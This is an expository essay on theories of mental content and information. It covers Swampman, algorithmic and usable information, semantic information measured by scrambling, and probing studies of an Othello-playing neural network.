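The full explanation of why frogs have the signal includes both properties. The cells respond to small dark moving things, and responding benefited frogs because enough of those things were food. If a snap uses 1 unit and a meal provides 3, as before, snapping gives a net gain on average when more than a third of the things are edible. That proportion determines whether frogs with such eyes do well, even though the eyes cannot detect it. A complete explanation of the correlation therefore doesn't require choosing between "food" and "small, dark and moving". The indeterminacy is still a difficulty for a theory of content, which has to choose in order to say exactly what the frog gets wrong.

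The disjunction problem is easier for these theories. If selection favoured an animal's horse detector for its responses to horses, and its responses to cows on dark nights did the animal no good, cows aren't part of the detector's content.

### Swampman

The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that a freak event in a swamp creates Swampman, a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a living man. Swampman walks, talks and appears to recognise friends, but he has no ancestors and has never learned anything. If content requires a history of selection, he has no thoughts when he first appears. *Making AI Intelligible* calls this "an arguably bad result", and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) uses the case to isolate the question of whether content needs the right historical origin.

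David Papineau denies that the case matters. In Demski's summary, he compares teleosemantics to the theory that water is H₂O. That theory doesn't have to account for an imaginary liquid that behaves exactly like water, and teleosemantics likewise only has to be true of creatures that exist.

Demski answers by distinguishing two senses of optimisation. A thing is *historically optimised* if some optimiser shaped it, and *structurally optimised* if we can predict well what it is like by assuming that it serves a purpose. Swampman's thoughts are only structurally optimised. Under a theory that requires only structural optimisation, he has thoughts, but "1+1=2" also has a meaning if drifting gas happens to form those symbols in space. A theory that requires historical optimisation excludes both. Demski regards this as a choice between two usable notions, not a refutation of either.

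Swampman might soon satisfy even the historical notion. As he looks round and corrects his first impressions, his brain starts to optimise his thoughts to fit the swamp, which gives them a history of their own. The gas disperses before this can happen. Shea's theory has a similar result, since learning and persistence can both stabilise what a creature does within its own lifetime.

James Diacoumis, whose comments prompted Demski's post, prefers an account that doesn't depend on history. On his view, a state has content if one mechanism produces it and another uses it in the right way, as a frog's visual system and tongue do. Swampman has such mechanisms and the gas doesn't, so this gives the verdicts that most people want. But Diacoumis concedes that if several parts of Swampman use the same state, it is unclear which of them fixes its content. When a state has a history of selection, that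 history can be used to identify the part it was selected to serve.

These replies concern what Swampman's states mean, not whether they match his surroundings. If he opens his eyes in front of a door, light from it reaches his retinas and his visual states follow the door's position, as they would in anyone else. This correlation has an ordinary causal explanation from the first moment, but no explanation by selection. By contrast, one of his apparent memories may match, in every detail, a door that the original man painted years ago, even though no light from that door ever reached Swampman and nothing in him has been corrected against it.

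Swampman's perceptual states would also be useless on a planet where light is too chaotic to carry information about distant objects. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* considers this case and suggests that even people who readily credit him with thoughts would hesitate to do so there. Selection explains why normal human eyes occur where light travels in straight lines, but Swampman's eyes would match his environment only by luck.

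## Information an agent can extract and act on

Selection and learning retain a correlation because it affects what an agent does. Most of the correlations in an agent at any moment have no such effect. The agent may be unable to extract the information, or may be able to extract it but do nothing that depends on it. Mutual information includes these correlations too. Computer scientists have developed narrower measures by limiting the computation an agent can perform, and physicists have done so by scrambling a correlation and measuring what the agent loses.

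### A message the robot can't read

Suppose a building has 33 doors, numbered 0 to 32, and a dispatcher wants to tell a robot which door its parcel is behind. To keep the number secret, the dispatcher cubes it and sends the remainder after division by 33. For door 5, the cube is 125 and the remainder is 26, which no other door gives. The secret key is 7. Anyone who has it can raise 26 to the seventh power, divide by 33, and get the remainder 5, which is the door number. This is a miniature version of RSA encryption. With only 33 doors, the robot could find the door without the key by encrypting each number until it got 26, but real messages use numbers hundreds of digits long, and reading one without the key takes an impractical amount of computing.

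Under situated-automata theory, the robot knows that the parcel is behind door 5 even if it doesn't have the key. Its memory holds 26, and in every possible state where its memory holds 26, the parcel is behind door 5. Mutual information gives the same verdict. If all the doors are equally likely, the stored number carries log₂ 33 ≈ 5.04 bits about the parcel's location, which is all there is. (This depends on the dispatcher using the same method in every run. If the dispatcher picked a new code at random each time, 26 could stand for any door.)

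Logicians call the general problem *logical omniscience*. Under the possible-states definition, an agent knows every logical truth and every consequence of what it knows, however long it would take to work them out. The definition suits designers, but Halpern, Moses and Vardi argue in *Algorithmic Knowledge* (1994) that it isn't enough when the agent itself has to act on what it knows.

### Knowledge an agent can compute

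Their remedy is to divide the agent's local state into an algorithm A and some data ℓ. Given a sentence φ and the data, the algorithm outputs "Yes", "No" or "?". Here "No" means that the agent doesn't know φ, not that φ is false, and "?" means that the algorithm can't tell whether the agent knows it. Writing X for algorithmic knowledge,

Xφ holds at (r, m) exactly when A(φ, ℓ) = "Yes",

where A and ℓ are the agent's algorithm and data at that point. A robot with the key can decrypt 26 and output "Yes" to "the parcel is behind door 5". A robot without the key outputs "?". Both have the old kind of knowledge, which Halpern and colleagues call implicit, but only the robot with the key has algorithmic knowledge.

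The definition requires the right answer to come from the algorithm that the agent actually has in its local state. Requiring only that some algorithm gives the right answer would be too weak. At any moment the agent either implicitly knows φ or doesn't, so either an algorithm that always outputs "Yes" or one that always outputs "No" is right. The agent could run both and still not know which is right.

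An algorithm is *sound* if it outputs "Yes" only when the agent implicitly knows φ and "No" only when it doesn't. An algorithm that always outputs "?" is sound but useless. An algorithm is *complete* if it never outputs "?". If it is both sound and complete, algorithmic and implicit knowledge coincide. If it isn't sound, X describes belief rather than knowledge, and the belief can be false. Suppose a robot's algorithm outputs "Yes" for "the door is open" whenever its latch is at 1. If the latch sticks at 1 and the door is closed, the robot falsely believes that the door is open, a mistake the possible-states definition cannot represent.

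This solution gives up part of what made process-based accounts attractive. The algorithm takes a sentence as its input, so someone has to supply a language whose sentences already have meanings. The robot may also answer "Yes" to "the parcel is behind door 5" and "?" to "the parcel is behind the door whose number is the square root of 25", though the two are equivalent. Without restrictions on the algorithm, algorithmic knowledge obeys no interesting logical principles of its own.

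The definition also doesn't require understanding. An algorithm that outputs "Yes" for Fermat's Last Theorem and "?" for everything else is sound, because the theorem is true in every possible state. A robot with this algorithm would have algorithmic knowledge of the theorem without being able to prove anything. However, a robot with only a jammed latch no longer counts as knowing the theorem.

Algorithmic knowledge is better than implicit knowledge at explaining what agents do. Two blackjack players may have seen the same cards, but only one may have a good method for working out whether to draw another. Halpern and colleagues also describe a computer that keeps sending a message to a second computer until it receives an acknowledgement. Meanwhile, a third computer may send the first a message that could only have been sent if the original had arrived. The first computer now implicitly knows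 that its message arrived, but its program checks only for the acknowledgement, so it keeps sending.

So an agent's algorithm helps to explain why a correlation affects its actions, but not how the correlation arose. For example, the robot with the key and the robot without it got the number 26 in the same way.

### How much a given reader can use

Algorithmic knowledge is all or nothing. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, introduce a version that comes in degrees. They start with a *predictive family* V, which is the set of rules that a reader can use to turn a record X into probabilities for some fact Y. The reader's remaining uncertainty is the lowest average surprise that any of these rules can achieve:

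H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of the average of log₂ [1 / f(y | x)].

The information that the reader can use is the reduction in uncertainty from having the record:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X),

where H_V(Y) is the reader's uncertainty without it. If V contains every possible rule, this is ordinary mutual information.

Suppose a robot uses two bits to encode whether a door is open. One bit, the key, is 0 or 1 at random. The robot sets the other bit, the mark, so that the two bits differ when the door is open and match when it is closed. The door is open half the time.

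| What the reader can do | Key and mark stored separately | A third bit, 1 if they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Add up the bits with fixed weights | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Compute any function | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Neither bit alone carries any information about the door, as with the scrambled marks on the computer case, so there is no reason to give either one a weight in a reader that can only add up weighted bits. But if the robot compares the two bits and stores the result, the same reader can extract the full bit of information about the door.

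Computation has therefore created usable information, though it cannot create mutual information. Flint was looking for this gain in the robot that turned months of readings into a timetable. Usable information is also asymmetric. Anyone can encrypt a door number, but few can decrypt the result, so a reader with limited time learns more about the encrypted message from the door number than about the door number from the encrypted message.

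Xu and colleagues require that V always let the reader ignore the record, so a record can't make the reader's predictions worse on average, though it can in a particular case. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that the usable information for a single case can be negative. This happens, for example, when someone trusts the latch that errs one time in ten and it is wrong.

The measure gives the right answer for rocks and computer cases only if V excludes the rules that would decode them, so somebody has to choose V. For an embedded agent, a reasonable choice is the set of rules that the rest of the agent can carry out. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) similarly treats usable information as what later stages of processing can exploit. If the robot's wheel circuit can only add up weighted bits, it can't use the coded record, even if an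 engineer could easily read it.

This shows what information the wheels could use, but not that they use it. For example, a robot may have a readable lamp bit next to its latch, with no wire connecting that bit to anything else.

### Swapping birds between forests

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, define *semantic information* as the information a system has about its environment that is causally necessary for the system to keep existing. They test whether the system uses its correlation with the environment by breaking that correlation.

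Suppose a thousand birds, each in a different forest, have hidden food for the winter and remember where. If we swap the birds between forests at random, the same memories and the same forests still exist, but the birds' memories no longer match the forests they are in. After a year, more of them will have starved than if we had left them in place. If we swap rocks between fields, they wear away at about the same rate. A hurricane moved to another stretch of equally warm ocean is about as likely to last the next hour.

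Formally, the swap replaces the joint distribution p(x, y) of system and environment with the product p(x)p(y). This keeps each one's own statistics but removes all the mutual information between them. The original and scrambled versions then run under the same dynamics for a chosen length of time. The *value* of the information is the system's final viability in the original version minus its final viability in the scrambled version.

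Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure viability by negative entropy. An organism is alive in only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of its matter. By one estimate, the possible arrangements of the atoms in an *E. coli* bacterium outnumber the living ones by about 2^46,000,000 to 1. If a system's entropy is high, its probability is spread over so many arrangements that it is very unlikely to be alive.

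Scrambling all of the information shows that some of it matters, but not which part. Suppose an animal has one bit about which of two places has food, along with 1,000 bits about irrelevant details. To isolate the useful bit, Kolchinsky and Wolpert group the environment's possible states. They scramble the system's information about which state within a group is the actual one, but keep its information about which group that state belongs to. Among the groupings that leave viability unchanged, they look for the one that preserves the least information. The amount it preserves is the amount of semantic information, which is 1 bit in this example.

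### An agent that looks for food

Their worked example has five places in a row. Food is equally likely to be in any of them, and the agent starts in the middle, at place 3. The agent has an internal "target", which always starts as the food's true location, so it has log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits of information about where the food is. At each step it moves towards its target, and it eats if the food is in the same place or next to it. It dies if it hasn't eaten after five steps.

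When the food is at 2, 3 or 4, the agent can eat without going anywhere, so it doesn't matter which of these places its target is. The best grouping therefore merges them and keeps 1 and 5 separate. The agent's information about these three groups is

2 × 0.2 × log₂(1/0.2) + 0.6 × log₂(1/0.6) ≈ 1.37 bits.

About 59% of its original information is semantic.

A full scramble makes the target unrelated to the food, so all 25 combinations of the two are equally likely. If the food is at 1, the agent starves when its target is 3, 4 or 5. If the food is at 5, it starves when its target is 1, 2 or 3. That is 6 of the 25 combinations, or 24%. Death adds 100 bits of entropy in the model, so scrambling should add about 24 bits. The full model, which includes details such as food that occasionally spoils, gives 22.1 bits.

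Kolchinsky and Wolpert compare this value with the minimum work needed to acquire the information. Acquiring 2.32 bits generally takes at least 2.32 × kT ln 2 of work, which could instead have lowered the agent's entropy directly by 2.32 bits. The value of the information is about 9.5 times that reduction.

The method also assigns content to each state. Once the unhelpful details are scrambled, the food is equally likely to be at 2, 3 or 4 when the target is 2. So on this account a target of 2 means "the food is somewhere in the middle", whereas under situated-automata theory the agent with that target knows the food is at 2.

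A second agent has the same information but moves away from its target.

| | Food-seeker | Food-avoider |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the food | 2.32 bits | 2.32 bits |
| Semantic part | 1.37 bits | 1.37 bits |
| Value of the information | 22.1 bits | −13.7 bits |

The avoider would live longer with a random target. Kolchinsky and Wolpert say that misrepresentation arises in their theory when the value is negative. But the avoider's target is exactly where the food is, so one could equally say that it represents the food correctly and responds badly. A similar question arose about the latch wired backwards. A negative value is also an average over many cases, so it can't identify a single mistake by a normally reliable animal, which is what a theory of error most needs to do.

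In this example the agent has all its information from the start, whereas the latch robot takes a new reading at every tick. For systems like the robot, Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure *transfer entropy*, the information that the agent's next state carries about the environment's present state beyond what the agent's present state already carries. They scramble this flow of information at each step without changing the starting conditions.

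By design, the theory does not depend on how a system came to be. If Swampman's eyesight keeps him from drowning, his visual states carry semantic information from the first moment. A bird whose memories matched its forest by luck would score as well as one that had hidden the food itself. Scrambling, like an agent's algorithm, therefore helps explain why a correlation matters for action, but causal history, selection or learning must explain how the correlation arose.

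### Foragers, synthetic cells and daisies

Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, applied the method to a simulated animal that crosses a plain looking for food. It senses food up to 4 units away, heads towards it, and collects anything within 1 unit. They measured viability by the animal's expected lifetime, and scrambled its information by adding random errors to the direction it sensed. They simulated 10,000 animals at each of 200 noise levels.

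Small errors in direction barely affected how long foragers lived. A forager heading for food 4 units away passes within reach of it if its direction is off by no more than sin⁻¹(1/4), or about 14.5 degrees. A sensor whose errors are spread evenly over that range supplies log₂(180/14.5) ≈ 3.6 bits per sighting. Foragers with more information than this lived about as long as those with perfect sensors, and their slightly longer routes made only a small difference. Foragers with less began to miss their targets, and their lifetimes fell sharply. Sowinski and colleagues found the same threshold for all four styles of movement they tried.

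A perfectly accurate direction would contain infinitely many bits, but the forager's reach determines how much precision matters to it. This result partly answers the earlier question of how precisely to measure a correlation.

*Synthetic Cells Extract Semantic Information From Their Environment* (Ruzzante, Del Moro and Magarini, 2023) describes a simulated artificial cell that releases a toxin when it detects a chemical from cancer cells. According to the review *Chemical Systems for Wetware Artificial Life*, the cell had 2.32 bits of information about its surroundings, of which 1.92 were semantic. Five equally likely conditions give these figures when two of them can be merged without loss.

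But "viability" in this model meant success in making the toxin, which is the designers' goal and does nothing to help the cell survive. *Semantic Information as a Measure of Synthetic Cells' Knowledge of the Environment* (Del Moro and Magarini, 2024) describes a system's functionality as a proxy for its existence, which overstates how closely the two are linked in a drug-delivery device.

Larger systems are harder to test in practice because the number of possible scrambles grows enormously. Sowinski, Ghoshal and Frank (2024), in *Exo-Daisy World*, studied a model planet where black daisies warm the surface by absorbing starlight and white daisies cool it by reflecting starlight. They measured viability by the share of habitable land that the daisies cover. They left out the scrambling step because it would have taken too much computation, so their results show how daisies and climate are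 correlated, but not how much of that correlation the daisies need. Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues (2025), in *The Physics of Life*, nevertheless list this model beside the foragers as a case where researchers found a threshold for semantic information.

### Is survival the right test?

The survival test works well for several of Flint's examples. Scrambling the marks on a computer's case doesn't shorten the computer's life, and the camera that records the cosmos lasts just as long with the wrong recordings. The test works less well for the ship that sank after its crew charted a coastline. Everyone drowns whether the chart is right or wrong, so by this test the chart contained no semantic information.

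Knowledge that doesn't affect an agent's survival also carries no semantic information. Suppose the latch robot's owner recharges and repairs it every night regardless of what it does. Scrambling its latch would make it hit doors, but the robot would last just as long. The latch therefore carries no semantic information, even though it guides everything the robot does.

The test can also find semantic information where nobody would speak of knowledge. Suppose pale moths live on pale trees and dark moths on dark trees, and we swap the moths at random. Birds will find and eat more of them. So the colour of a moth's wings carries semantic information about the bark, although it doesn't guide anything the moth does. The test detects a fit between system and environment that the system needs, and using information is only one way to have such a fit.

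Bartlett (2024), in *Causal Leverage Density*, objects that information can matter greatly without affecting its holder's survival. If someone had scrambled the Buddha's early insights, he might have lived an equally long life as an ordinary prince, but the next 2,500 years would have gone very differently. Bartlett therefore compares the full distributions of final states with and without the scramble, and divides the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them by the number of bits scrambled.

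This means the account no longer depends on survival, but it again seems to credit rocks with knowledge. Suppose a rock has a permanent mark of one of two kinds. If we replace it with a mark chosen at random, the rock ends up in a different state half the time, and the score is about 0.31 per bit. The Jensen–Shannon divergence cannot exceed 1 bit, so scrambling a million bits of the Buddha's teachings would score at most one millionth per bit, however much history changed. One could ignore the rock's mark and count only differences in outcomes that matter, but then someone has to say which outcomes those are.

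Kolchinsky and Wolpert wanted to avoid that choice, because information that serves an assigned goal has meaning for whoever assigned it rather than for the system. But they concede that in their framework the scientist chooses the viability function. Negative entropy is only one option, and it has odd consequences. For example, it may not register a change from a human to a rhinoceros, because both have low entropy. Kolchinsky and Wolpert reply that almost any goal requires an agent to go on existing, and that it may be possible to derive viability from a system's own dynamics. Bartlett and colleagues, who include Kolchinsky, go further and say that viability isn't imposed from outside. That may be right for a cell, which falls apart when it stops maintaining itself, but it is plainly wrong for the toxin-making device.

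We don't need a natural measure if we only want to explain behaviour. We can scramble the robot's latch and count how often the robot still gets through the door. This shows how much its success at that task, which we chose, depends on the correlation.

### Reading a game board from a network

Researchers who study trained neural networks similarly distinguish information that is present in a network from information that the network uses. They can record the network's *activations*, the numbers its units compute as it processes an input, and train a small separate model, called a *probe*, to predict some fact from them. If the probe succeeds, the fact can be decoded from the activations. To test whether the network uses that fact, they change the activations and see whether the output changes to match.

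In the best-known case, described in *Emergent World Representations* (2022), a network learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from nothing but lists of earlier moves. Under the rules of Othello, the moves determine the board position, so any complete record of the moves carries full information about it. So does any set of activations from which the moves could be recovered. Measuring mutual information therefore can't show whether the network has computed the board position, so the choice of decoder is important.

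The experimenters trained one probe for each of the 64 squares to classify it as black, white or empty. Probes that could only take weighted sums of the activations did poorly, but those with an extra layer of processing were highly accurate. This could mean that the network encodes the board in a complicated way, or that the more powerful probes were computing part of the board state themselves.

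A follow-up, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), found that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, which a weighted sum can read. The earlier simple probes had been used to read whether the disc was black or white. A disc is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's turn, and a weighted sum can't compute this from whose disc it is and whose turn it is, for the same reason that it couldn't decode the robot's key and mark. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a simple probe succeeds even on a network with a single layer.

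None of this shows that the network uses the board. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the discovery to hearing something repeatedly call out legal moves in your game, then finding two kinds of seeds laid out in a grid that matches your board. The grid suggests that the caller relies on it, but to be sure, you would have to move a seed and check whether the next call changes.

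The Othello experimenters did the equivalent by altering the network's activations to match a different board, and its predictions shifted towards moves that were legal on that board. The 2022 study claimed only that the encoded board could control the network's behaviour in certain situations. The follow-up got a similar result with a much simpler change to the activations. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) concludes that the encoded board helps cause the network's moves.

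*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extended the finding to seven kinds of language model, including versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. It trained them on Othello and compared their internal representations with one another, and it presents this comparison as more direct evidence that such models learn the board. Similar encodings in different networks would suggest that the correlation with the board came from the game data. The comparison can't replace the experiments that changed the activations, because two networks could share an encoding that neither uses.

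*Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) distinguishes information that is present, information that a causal mechanism can transmit, and information whose use contributes to a function. A probe finds information that is present in a readable form. The changes to the Othello network show that its information about the board also reaches the output. They also show that this information serves the task, because a network that represents the board incorrectly predicts moves that are illegal in the real game.

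A change that had no effect would be harder to interpret. The network might not use the information, or it might use a second copy stored elsewhere. A robot with two good latches, either of which can start the wheels, would still get through an open door if someone reset one of them to 0. An experimenter who tested the latches one at a time might therefore conclude that the robot used neither.
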